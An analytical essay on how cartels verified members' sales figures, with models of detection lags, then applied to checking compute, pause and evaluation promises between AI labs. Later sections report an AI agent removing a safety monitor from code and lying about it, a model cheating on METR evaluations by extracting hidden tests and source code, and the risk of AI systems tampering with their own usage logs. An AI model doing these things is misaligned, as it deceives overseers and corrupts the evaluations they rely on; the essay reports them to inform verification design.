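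The evidence for audits in other cartels is weaker than it looks. Harrington names vitamins, plasterboard and citric acid as cartels that sought independent verification, and Sugaya and Wolitzky, citing him, say that industry groups and accounting firms audited the members of all three. But the audit he describes under plasterboard involved two companies, Arjo Wiggins Appleton (AWA) and Sarrió (Torraspapel), which the European Commission's *Carbonless paper* (2001) names as members of a cartel in self-copying paper. He seems to have assigned the audit to the wrong industry.

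At a meeting about the French market, an AWA employee who doubted Sarrió's figures asked to check its sales at Sarrió's premises, and Sarrió agreed, so this wasn't an outside audit either. AWA had about a third of the European market and had threatened to push prices down if others broke the agreement, so Sarrió may not have felt free to refuse. The employee's findings are unknown. On another occasion, the Commission compared the volumes that the paper producers had exchanged at a meeting with their real sales and found the figures accurate.

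### Members that reported false figures

The clearest case of an intermediary passing on bad data comes from the plasterboard industry. Gyproc, one of the producers, said it agreed in 1984 or 1985 with Knauf, Rigips and a Norgips subsidiary to share the German market. All four reported their sales to a neutral consultancy, which calculated market shares and told each firm only its own share. According to the European Commission's plasterboard decision, a Gyproc manager realised that competitors were leaving out some of their sales.

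A firm that reported honestly would have appeared to oversell, like firm C in the earlier invented example. If it then cut back, it left more of the market to the firms that lied. It saw only its own share, so it couldn't tell which rival's figure to question.

Gyproc said it no longer felt bound by the agreement once its manager noticed the false figures. All the firms stopped reporting to the consultancy after BPB, a British producer, bought Rigips in 1987. Gyproc had reasons to play down its part, and the Commission pointed out that an internal Gyproc memo suggests the agreement still formally existed in 1988.

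False reporting continued in the 1990s, when BPB, Knauf and Lafarge exchanged sales figures directly. BPB accepted that it had deliberately given its competitors reliable data for the United Kingdom, through a channel between the British subsidiaries, while one of its senior people was falsifying the figures for other markets. Its rivals could not have inferred from the reliable UK data that the other figures were accurate too.

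In the cartel for sorbates, a group of food preservatives, export statistics that the members did not control exposed false sales reports. The German company Hoechst and four Japanese producers shared the market. Before each joint meeting, one of the Japanese firms, Daicel, collected the other Japanese firms' sales figures, which nobody verified. But Japan's published export statistics showed more sorbates leaving the country than the producers had declared. The group called the difference "grey material".

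Hoechst could use the export statistics to check the Japanese producers as a group, but not each firm. The Japanese producers could not check Hoechst in the same way because they could not get the official German data. The statistics were useful because they did not depend on what the producers told one another. A verifier at an AI lab would have a similar advantage if it could compare the lab's records with someone else's figures.

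Audits can also fail when a company knows what the auditors will look at. In the lysine cartel, a manager at Ajinomoto compiled the scorecards for the other companies. Yet according to a January 1994 memo, which Harrington quotes from James Lieber's book on the case, Ajinomoto had kept 3,500 tons of lysine away from the cartel's auditors. That is nearly 5 per cent of its 1992 quota. Another line reads: "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business."

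A year later the lysine producers met in Atlanta and were pleased to find very little difference between their quotas and their reported sales. The real differences were probably larger, because Ajinomoto was hiding some of its tonnage and Cheil, by its own account, was understating its sales. Yet Harrington considers the cartel highly effective from late 1993 onwards, so some lying evidently did not destroy it. He takes the members' reliance on the figures as a sign that they thought there were limits to how much anyone could misreport.

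A cartel that divides up customers can survive much larger errors. In the 1990s only two companies, Merck and Aventis (formerly Rhône-Poulenc), made pharmaceutical-grade methylglucamine, a chemical used in X-ray media. They agreed not to compete for each other's customers and never set up a systematic exchange of sales data. Merck believed that each company had half the market, but its own share was around 65 per cent.

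None of Harrington's examples of false reporting came to light through an audit. This is only limited evidence against auditing, because a firm that expects an audit may report honestly and leave the auditor nothing to find. The Commission also had little reason to record what each audit found, since it was investigating whether the companies had colluded, not how honestly they had treated one another. The lysine memo shows that at least one company planned around its auditors. These cases don't establish how often others did so, or how often they would have lied more without an audit.

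### Disputes that accurate figures could not settle

Even members who believe one another's figures still have to agree on quotas. *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) lists agreeing on terms as the first challenge any cartel faces. The peroxide producers failed to agree in their cartel's last year, and the plasterboard producers had the same trouble in Germany, where better information seems to have made agreement harder.

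In June 1996, during an industry conference in Versailles, senior managers of BPB, Knauf, Lafarge and Gyproc told one another what they had sold in Germany in 1995. Gyproc had estimated the market at 210 to 220 million square metres, but the four firms' figures came to 230 to 240 million. (The public version of the decision gives ranges to protect the companies.) A firm that sold 23 million square metres would have had 10.7 per cent of a market of 215 million, but only 9.8 per cent of one of 235 million. Lafarge's manager remembered that Gyproc's manager was upset to learn that Gyproc was fourth in Germany, not third, and suspected a plot.

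According to Gyproc, the others offered it a share of about 10 per cent. Its manager wanted more, citing the agreement from the 1980s and a factory Gyproc had opened in Germany in 1995. That autumn the four firms began sending their quarterly sales to the independent consultant, who returned only the total. Withholding each firm's figures had limited value, because Gyproc was also giving its exact figures to BPB and believed BPB passed them on.

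The consultant's totals did not end the argument. In March 1997 Gyproc's manager wrote in his diary that Knauf wanted an extra percentage point at Gyproc's expense, and that BPB had recently refused to give the consultant its figure. He added, "The whole problem lies with the 1% market share in Germany." It is unclear from the note whether the quota dispute caused BPB's refusal or the refusal caused the dispute, or whether the two were unrelated.

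The managers met again in The Hague in May 1998, and each named the market share he wanted. The claims added up to 101 per cent. The others pressed Gyproc to ask for less, but it refused. Somebody suggested removing the extra point by reducing all four claims proportionally, which would have reduced a 12 per cent claim by about an eighth of a percentage point. The managers reached no decision.

BPB, Knauf and Lafarge all denied agreeing on German market shares. The Commission concluded that the four companies had agreed on the principle of sharing the market but not on the percentages. Its case covered conduct in several countries. Agence Europe's *Court of First Instance upholds most of fines imposed* (2008) reported that the court upheld the fines that year, except that it cut BPB's by 10 per cent because the company had supplied information.

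In the lysine cartel, threats did more than figures to settle the quotas. Harrington writes that the producers at first agreed on prices but not on how to divide sales, although his later paper with Skrzypacz lists quotas for 1992. The price rose to 98 cents a pound after November 1992 but was back down to 68 cents by March 1993. When one producer, Sewon, demanded 50,000 tons instead of 37,000, ADM threatened to cut the American price to $1.30 a kilo and to sell five times as much in Sewon's home market. Sewon's target price was $2.20 a kilo. Ajinomoto also threatened to file an anti-dumping complaint in Europe, and Sewon gave way.

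A member may also accept the figures and the quotas but not want to pay. In November 1991, the citric acid producers compared their sales and found that Haarmann & Reimer was far over its quota and ADM about as far under. Under their rules, Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM. It was reluctant until the cartel's chairman, a manager at another member, Hoffmann-La Roche, insisted that the cartel could not last if members ignored this part of the agreement. The members had intended their monthly reports to prevent such purchases by giving any company ahead of its quota time to slow its sales before the end of the year.

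The citric acid cartel's problems worsened from 1993, when imports from China rose sharply. Its share of world output fell from 70 per cent to 52 per cent between 1992 and 1994. Until the cartel ended in May 1995, members accused one another, and Jungbunzlauer in particular, of cheating. The monthly reports covered tons sold, so they could show who had sold too much but not who was offering secret discounts to keep customers from buying from China.

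The vitamin C producers also faced growing Chinese competition, and from early 1993 they disagreed about what to do. Roche wanted everyone to sell less to support the price. Takeda preferred to buy up the Chinese output, but the others rejected this. Eventually they agreed to cut the quotas of Roche, BASF and Merck by 2.5 per cent and Takeda's by 2.2 per cent, but Takeda did not comply until the other three threatened to end the arrangement. Chinese producers kept expanding, the price had fallen by about a third by 1995, and the cartel collapsed that year or the next.

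## How much must an intermediary reveal for rivals to keep an agreement?

The lysine cartel survived some false reporting. A cartel needs each member to expect to lose more by cheating than it gains. That expectation depends on how soon the others find out and how they respond. Less obviously, it also depends on how much the member knows about its rivals when it decides whether to cheat.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

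Suppose a firm earns *c* in each period it complies. If it cheats, it earns *d* in each of the *L* periods before the others notice (the detection lag), and *p* in every period after that, because they punish it, where *d* > *c* > *p*. The firm values early profits more than late ones. Its discount factor, δ, is what one euro arriving next period is worth to it today, so at δ = 0.95 that euro is worth 95 cents.

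Complying for ever is worth *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c* / (1 − δ). A firm that cheats collects *d* for *L* periods and *p* from then on, which is worth

[*d*(1 − δᴸ) + *p*δᴸ] / (1 − δ).

Compliance pays if *c* is at least as large as the expression in square brackets. Rearranging gives

δᴸ ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*).

The top of the fraction is what the firm gains per period by cheating, and the bottom is how far its earnings fall once the others catch it.

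If *c* = 10, *d* = 16, *p* = 6 and δ = 0.95 a month, the fraction is 6/10, or 0.6. Since 0.95 to the ninth power is about 0.63 and to the tenth about 0.599, the lag can be at most nine months. Complying is worth 200 in total. Cheating is worth about 194 if the others need nine months to notice and just over 200 if they need ten.

An auditor can also miss cheating. If each check detects it with probability *q*, and the cheating continues until it is detected, the fraction becomes (*d* − *c*) / [(*d* − *c*) + *q*(*c* − *p*)], and *L* is the time between checks. The table changes one number at a time.

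| Change to the example | Longest workable lag |
|---|---|
| None | 9 months |
| Cheating earns 20 instead of 16 | 6 months |
| Punishment leaves the cheat with nothing | 19 months |
| Discount factor of 0.90 a month | 4 months |
| Each check misses half of all cheating | 5 months |

A firm can start cheating the day after the auditor leaves, so the longest gap between audits matters more than the average gap. On these invented figures, the yearly audits in the heat-stabiliser cartels would have come too late. The peroxide cartel's audits, every three to six months, would have been frequent enough if they reliably detected cheating.

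### Why better information can help a cheat

The copper-tube and graphite producers took trouble to keep firm-level data from one another. Sugaya and Wolitzky tried to explain why a cartel might want that. More information helps a cartel by making deviations easier to detect and by helping members choose the most profitable prices for current conditions. But a member that knows more about its rivals' markets can also choose a better time to cheat and a better price to cheat at.

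They illustrate the danger with an old story about two sellers who each take a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Suppose half the days are sunny, and a seller with the right goods earns 100 if the other has the wrong ones and 40 if both have the right ones. The wrong goods earn nothing. (The figures are invented.) If nobody knows the weather in advance, one seller can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each earns 50 on average. With a reliable forecast, both bring whatever will sell that day and each earn 40.

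In Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem, each firm can serve its home market more cheaply than its rivals can, and the firms agree to stay out of one another's home markets. A firm can always tell when a rival has entered its home market, so extra data don't help with detection. They don't help with coordination either, because a firm needs only its own costs and past sales to set its home price. The firms also know one another's costs, so they can hold an intruder's later profits down to zero. In this setting, more information can only improve the opportunities for cheating. Firms that know more about one another therefore need at least as much patience to keep the agreement, and strictly more under some further technical conditions.

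One of their examples illustrates the size of the effect. Demand in each market is 3 or 4 units minus the price, and production costs nothing at home and 1 per unit abroad. Suppose demand stays the same from one period to the next 90 per cent of the time. A home firm then charges 1.55 after a weak period and 1.95 after a strong one. An intruder that knows only the industry total can't tell weak markets from strong ones, so its best plan is to charge just below 1.55 everywhere, which earns about 1.07 per market on average. If it can see each rival's sales, it charges just below 1.55 in the weak markets and just below 1.95 in the strong ones, and earns about 1.35. The punishment is no worse than before, so a firm must be more patient to resist intruding.

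Few real markets fit these assumptions exactly. When entry is harder to detect, the firms need some information to catch intruders, and Sugaya and Wolitzky find that an intermediate amount works best. The ideal amount of information falls as demand becomes steadier, because last month's figures then better predict where cheating will be profitable this month. In a version of the model where information also helps the firms set their own prices, the ideal amount rises with their patience. Wolitzky told MIT News (2018) that he would like a thorough account of when information helps collusion and when it hinders it.

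A simpler explanation for sharing only totals is that firms may be more willing to report at all if their rivals won't see the figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge this, but reply that their own explanation would still hold for a cartel that could inspect its members' books.

### A rival that does not know which price comes next

Secrecy can help even if demand and costs never change. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, two firms each have a home market, which they can supply for free and whose customers buy one unit per period at any price up to 1 euro. Firm 2 can also sell in firm 1's market, at a cost of 70 cents per unit, but firm 1 can't sell in firm 2's. Both firms are so impatient, with a discount factor of 0.1485, that earning 1 euro in every future period is worth only about 17.4 cents to them today.

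If firm 1 always charged 1 euro, firm 2 would undercut it and make almost 30 cents, which is more than the 17.4 cents it would lose when cooperation ended. At 85 cents, firm 2 could make only 15 cents by entering, so it would stay out. But then firm 1 would be tempted to charge 1 euro once, because the extra 15 cents is slightly more than a future of selling at 85 cents is worth, about 14.8 cents.

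An intermediary can solve this by telling firm 1 to alternate between 1 euro and 85 cents. It chooses the starting price at random and doesn't tell firm 2. Firm 2 could undercut the low price and make 15 cents for certain, or undercut the high price and make 30 cents half the time. Its expected gain is 15 cents either way, so it stays out. Firm 1 accepts the low price because the high one comes next, which raises the value of its future profits to about 17.1 cents. If either firm disobeys, the intermediary tells both to charge nothing from then on.

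If firm 2 could see past prices, it would know when the next 1-euro period was due and enter then. It could also learn this from one of firm 1's customers, so keeping the intermediary silent would not be enough to prevent entry if customers talk.

The published proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. Firms with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 would be that impatient only if each period lasted about three years. The range also seems to be wrong. At 0.1485, firm 1 could charge a constant 86 cents and let firm 2 see it, and neither firm would profit by deviating. Firm 2 would gain 16 cents by entering but lose 17.4, and firm 1 would gain 14 cents by raising its price but lose about 15. The argument does appear to work just below 0.133, where no constant price satisfies both firms. The example therefore supports the claim that secrecy can help in principle, but it gives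 little reason to expect this in an ordinary cartel.

### What a published total can do

In *Information exchange in cartels*, Awaya and Krishna (2020) studied Stigler's problem of secret price cuts in a market where each firm's sales are too erratic to reveal the cuts. They found that if a third party published the industry's total sales, the firms could, under certain conditions, earn nearly as much as a monopoly.

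An industry total can reveal cheating because the ups and downs of individual firms largely cancel out. Suppose ten firms each sell about 1,000 tons a month, give or take 100. Most of that variation comes from customers moving between them, so the total of 10,000 usually varies by only 30. One firm secretly cuts its price and sells 300 tons more, half taken from rivals and half from customers buying more at the lower price. Each rival loses about 17 tons, which it can't distinguish from bad luck. But the total rises by 150 tons, five times its usual variation, so everyone can see that something is wrong.

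The total doesn't show which firm cut its price, so the others can't tell who cheated. Earlier theory suggested that this was a serious obstacle, since partners who see only their joint results have trouble cooperating. Awaya and Krishna's result means the obstacle can be small when the total is a reliable enough signal.

Total sales don't reveal a secret discount if customers buy the same amount whatever the price, because the discount only moves sales from one firm to another. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume this kind of demand in their model and think it plausible for citric acid and vitamins, whose makers exchanged firm-level data.

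Awaya and Krishna's result is compatible with Sugaya and Wolitzky's because the first compares publishing totals with publishing nothing, while the second compares totals with firm-level data. Totals can be much better for a cartel than no published data and, in some markets, better than full disclosure. In other markets full disclosure is best, as Sugaya and Wolitzky have proved elsewhere for a standard model of firms that sell differentiated products. In *Collusion and Information Exchange*, Awaya (2019) surveys both kinds of exchange and argues that each can raise a cartel's profits above what firms could earn if they saw only their own sales.

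### Payments that make honest reports worthwhile

A published total is only as accurate as the reports behind it. Before studying false reports, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, studied firms that could see one another's sales but not their prices. In the markets they examined, punishing every firm alike could not sustain any collusion, but making firms that sold above their quotas compensate those that sold below could.

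Such a payment works like a tax on extra sales. The producer in the earlier example made 35 euros on each ton it secretly sold beyond its quota. If it has to pay the others 35 euros for every ton above quota, it gains nothing from the discount.

In Harrington and Skrzypacz's 2011 model, sales are secret as well. In each period the firms set prices, learn their own sales, report them simultaneously and then make payments. The other firms share each payment equally. Each ton a firm hides now saves it 35 euros.

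The group can discourage firms from underreporting sales by making the whole arrangement more likely to break down when reported sales are low. A firm that hides sales then saves on payments but risks its future profits. Sometimes reported sales will be low only because demand was weak, and honest firms will suffer for it. These losses grow as demand becomes less stable, which helps explain why the model requires fairly stable demand.

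It also matters that no member sees the others' reports before submitting its own. In the citric acid cartel, four members sent their figures to an executive at the fifth, Hoffmann-La Roche, which added its own after seeing theirs. An outsider with no sales to report would not have had that advantage.

Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, notes that members of several cartels reported their sales to one another every month or even every week, while reliable figures often arrived about a year later, from auditors, annual reports or trade statistics. He asks what use the early reports were if nobody could check them at the time.

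His answer depends on lying being easier to prove than undercutting. As Stigler saw, lost sales don't prove that a rival has cut its price, and even accurate sales figures may not show whether it did. But when those figures contradict an earlier report, the firm that filed it must have lied. The others can threaten a price war over lies, and if the threat works, they never have to carry it out. Honest reports also let them correct a chance shift in market shares quickly, by moving some sales back, instead of fighting over it. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, likewise found conditions under which firms can collude almost perfectly with unverified talk but not without communicating.

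None of this helps rivals catch a firm sooner if it both undercuts them and lies about it. The firm can continue until the reliable figures arrive, and in the nine-month example a year is too long to wait for them.

### Withholding news of a boom

The intermediaries considered so far handle information about what the firms have done. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, consider an intermediary that knows more about demand than its clients do and can choose what to tell them. One example is a company whose software recommends prices to competitors.

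A price agreement is most fragile in a boom, when a firm that undercuts its rivals can take the most business. If the firms know that demand is strong, they have to lower the agreed price until cheating is no longer profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the intermediary can do better by telling the firms the exact level of demand when it is weak, and otherwise only that it is above some level.

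Suppose two firms with no production costs sell the same product and have a discount factor of 0.575. Demand in each period is 6, 10 or 14 units minus the price, with equal probability. The table shows the best prices they can sustain if they always know demand, and the prices if an intermediary tells them only whether demand is weak.

| | Firms know demand | Intermediary reveals only weak demand |
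|---|---|---|
| Price when demand is weak (6) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Price when demand is medium (10) | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Price when demand is strong (14) | 2.41 | 6.00 |
| Average joint profit | 20.6 | 27.0 |

When the firms hear that demand isn't weak, they charge 6 and expect to share a profit of 36. Either firm could take all of it by charging slightly less, but it would gain 18 and lose future profits worth about 18.3. If the firms knew that demand was strong, the most profitable price would be 7, for a profit of 49. Undercutting would then gain a firm 24.5, so the agreement would not hold at that price. In two of the three cases, customers pay more under the intermediary's policy than when the firms know demand, and in the third they pay the same.

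No disclosure policy works in this model unless the discount factor is at least (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of firms. This is the compliance inequality again. A firm that complies gets 1/*n* of the profit each period, while a firm that cheats gets all of it for one period and nothing afterwards. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and ten firms need at least 0.9.

How much the intermediary should disclose depends on the market. It should disclose everything when products differ and demand is linear, but it may do better to hide either high or low demand when the firms have limited capacity.

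Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the Kumatori Contractors Cooperative in Japan, which organised a bidding ring for public construction contracts. For the largest project, its director collected the detailed plans from the invited bidders so that a firm thinking of defecting would find it harder to estimate the costs. They also discuss RealPage, an American company that recommends rents to landlords and gives them less data than it holds. RealPage apparently withheld the data to reduce antitrust risk, and the economists say they have no direct evidence that it did so to keep clients from departing from its recommendations.

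### What the models take for granted

The example with alternating prices assumes that the intermediary sees the firms' actual prices directly and passes on its instructions faithfully. Sugaya and Wolitzky defend the first assumption by citing the cartel audits that Harrington lists, including the doubtful one in plasterboard. They add that an earlier version of their paper replaced direct observation with a more complicated scheme that works if profits are noisy.

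Awaya and Krishna assume that the published total is accurate, perhaps because someone has audited it. Their example is AC-Treuhand, which they name as the lysine cartel's auditor, but this is probably a mix-up. The European Commission decisions that Spector quotes describe how a different Swiss firm, Schweizerische Treuhandgesellschaft, Coopers & Lybrand, audited citric acid sales. Both firms' names contain *Treuhand*, German for trusteeship. Harrington and Skrzypacz's 2011 model doesn't require an auditor.

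The intermediary in the 2026 paper follows a rule that its clients know, sends them all the same message and wants to maximise their joint profit. Real intermediaries may have other goals. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention Harrington's point that a company selling pricing software might prefer to widen the gap between its customers' profits and those of firms that don't buy the software.

None of these models includes a reason for the intermediary to stay honest. The intermediary that tells firm 1 to alternate its prices could sell firm 2 the date of the next 1-euro period. Firm 2 would make 30 cents by entering then and lose 17.4 cents, so it should be willing to pay up to about 12 cents for the tip. Sending everyone the same message removes that temptation, but an intermediary could still falsify the message for a member that paid it.

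The models also start from terms that everyone has accepted, so they leave out the quarrels over quotas that broke up the peroxide cartel. The compliance inequality assumes *p* is the same however long the cheating lasted, but a firm might use the undetected months to build a lead that its rivals can't take away afterwards. If that lead raises *p* to the level of *c*, the fraction reaches 1 and even a lag of one period is too long. This possibility is more worrying for AI labs than for peroxide makers.

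## Which promises between AI labs could an outsider check, and would a breach be found in time?

Selling a ton of peroxide left an invoice in the seller's files, a matching one in the buyer's, and a drop in the warehouse stock. A seller that wanted to hide the sale had to deal with all three. Some promises that AI labs could make to one another would leave nearly as many traces, while others would leave only a memo recording someone's opinion. The table starts with the promises that would leave the most traces.

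| Promise | Record | Who could falsify it | How a verifier might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training stays below a limit | Job logs, chip counts, cloud and electricity bills | Engineers who split up a training run or label it as something else | Chip-hours that the logs don't explain |
| No training of a named kind before a certain date | The same logs, plus the original schedule | Managers who invent an earlier schedule or rename the work | Large jobs during the pause, or a schedule that differs from an earlier copy |
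| Certain tests before release | Test settings, transcripts and scores | Staff who test a weaker version or report only the best result | Different results when the verifier repeats the tests |
| Security controls | Access logs and system settings | Administrators who control the logs | An attempt to get in without permission succeeds |
| Limits on using a new model inside the lab | Usage logs | Researchers who mislabel their work, and possibly the model itself | A sample of sessions doesn't match the labels |
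| The risk is acceptable | A written argument and its approval | Nobody needs to, since the writers may just be too optimistic | The verifier reads the argument and disagrees |

### Chip-hours and starting dates

AI labs train models on specialised chips, so a verifier can account for chip time roughly as the peroxide auditor could account for stock. A hypothetical lab with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs show 20 million for training, 40 million for serving customers and 4 million for repairs and idle time, the verifier asks the lab about the other 8 million.

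The lab could instead hide a training run among the 40 million chip-hours for customers, much as a producer could book tons under another product. The verifier would compare that figure with what customers had paid for. Bills from cloud companies and electricity suppliers would also help because, like Japan's sorbate export statistics, they don't come from the firm under suspicion. These checks would miss chips rented through a company unknown to the verifier, unless somebody followed the payments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes the allocation of computing power among the non-public information that auditors should see.

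Even if an outsider can count chip-hours accurately, a promise to limit them may not limit how capable models become, because a lab with better methods can build a more capable model from the same number of chip-hours.

To check a pause, a verifier needs the same logs and the schedule that the lab claims to have changed. Anthropic says its delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January. A lab that had always meant to start in January could announce a November date and then "delay" it. If the lab had given a verifier its schedule months earlier, the verifier could check both dates. The labs would also have to agree on what they were pausing, because chips freed from pretraining can be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward.

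### Tests, locks and internal use

Anthropic (2026) lists four ways the company fell short of its safety policy in the policy's first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late, which any outsider could have spotted by checking the dates. It also left some basic techniques out of certain tests, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This omission matters more, because a badly run test makes a model look less capable than it is, and only an expert reading the test settings would notice. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

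Security controls are easier to test directly. In 2024 Anthropic planned to give staff only temporary access to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and to require a reason and a colleague's approval. A verifier can test this by requesting the weights without giving a reason, but a refusal wouldn't show that a foreign intelligence service would fail to get them. A lab can also narrow the standard. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security levels had to withstand, so rivals would want a standard that no single lab could change.

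Whether a lab has kept to a limit on internal use depends heavily on how its research is labelled. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides where that work ends. The line is often unclear even to honest people. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful.

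A lab's own product may also alter its usage logs, a problem no chemical company had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its current voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems inside a lab could manipulate the evidence about their own safety. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its GPT-6 Astra model had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A verifier would therefore want the logs stored where the lab's models can't change them.

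A lab's judgement that risk is acceptable is the hardest for an outsider to check, because it is the least like an invoice that an auditor can verify. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make this judgement, usually without needing the board's approval. The company plans a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review won't assess whether the judgement was right.

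The thresholds behind such judgements are hard to define precisely. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and July 2026 and said it had "proven difficult to operationalize". When it decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, it admitted that such decisions had become "more subjective than we would like".

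Money can influence these judgements too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a flaw that Anthropic saw in its old policy. Crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. A lysine producer with excess sales had the same reason to keep quiet, but its tonnage was a fact that others could look up.

### One model and three scores

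AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing AI as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Labs that promised to pace AI would need a way to measure capability. One candidate is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, tried to measure it that June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected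 answer.

The result depended on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR called none of these figures robust. If the labs had promised not to release a model with a time horizon above 24 hours, OpenAI would have kept the promise under METR's standard method and broken it under the other two. Even the standard result would be open to honest dispute, because its interval runs from far below 24 hours to far above it.

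The comparison with other labs' models is just as fragile. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success multiplies the estimate by more than 20, which would change the ranking unless the rivals' scores rose similarly. METR also believes that prompts and instruction wording affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different scores from the same model.

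METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That may well be right, but a rival that distrusted OpenAI would again be relying partly on information from OpenAI.

### What a shared yardstick would have to fix

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, log-perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next, so a lower number means better prediction. Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and a recent model at 0.76, and said he expected powerful new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

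OpenAI's chief scientist suggested "common limits", based partly on this measure, that labs would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI. He did not name the first limit or say when it should apply (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

Different labs' figures aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. In an invented example, two models predict the same file equally well, so the values of −ln(probability) add up to 1,000 for each. The model that splits the file into 1,300 tokens averages 0.77 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,500 averages 0.67 and appears to have passed the point that concerns Pachocki. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the file instead would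 remove the difference.

Other differences would remain. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which its rivals don't have. He also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

Whichever measure the labs chose, they would have to settle several details in advance:

- Which version of a model counts. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.
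- Which tasks or texts everyone uses, and who keeps them secret. Harack warns that a developer that knows the tests can "teach to the test".
- Which tools and prompts the model gets, how many attempts, and how much computing power.
- What counts as cheating and how it affects the score.
- How uncertain a result can be before it counts as a breach. With an interval of 5 to 40 hours, the labs would need to know whether the limit applies to the middle or the top.

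They would also need the same depth of access. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. They describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend that the leading labs aim for AAL-2 in the near term, which would give auditors more access and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A distrustful rival would want that assurance most, but Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

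### When finding out is already too late

In the earlier inequality, δᴸ ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*), a firm earns *c* a month by complying, *d* by cheating and *p* after the others find out. With *c* = 10, *d* = 16 and *p* = 6, complying was worthwhile only if the others would detect cheating within nine months.

In a cartel, *p* was low because the other members could respond to cheating by cutting their prices. An AI lab that secretly trains a stronger model may still have the model, the customers it won and the faster research after its rivals find out. If this lead lasts, *p* may be no lower than *c*, and then any delay in detection would be too long to deter cheating.

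The lead might also grow while the breach stays hidden. Suppose *p* starts at 6 and rises by 1 for every undetected month. After three months, *p* is 9 and cheating is worth just under 200 in total, against 200 for complying. After four months, *p* is 10 and cheating is worth about 222, so the longest workable lag falls from nine months to three.

Ordinary reporting could easily be slower than that. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days earlier. A breach that began just after one report's cut-off date might not appear in print for about seven months. (If Anthropic decides that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones, it promises a public analysis within 30 days of that decision.)

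It is hard to know how long a lead would last. Pachocki warned that AI could start accelerating its own development as soon as 2027, and if each model helps build the next, an early lead could grow. But Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June 2026. If he was right, leads at that time could shrink within months.

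Continuous access would shorten the lag. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly, because they think an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Early detection is especially useful for large training runs, because a lab spends money on them for weeks or months before it has anything to sell. If an evaluator discovers a run in its second week, the lab has gained very little from it. Early detection helps less with small experiments, because a better training method can be useful the day it works, and the lab will keep the method even if the breach is found.

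Many breaches would also bring only small gains. If skipping a test raised a lab's earnings from 10 to 10.5 a month, instead of to 16, and *p* were 6, the fraction would be only one-ninth and the lag could be as long as 42 months. Evaluators could check for such breaches infrequently, which would leave them more time to look for secret training.

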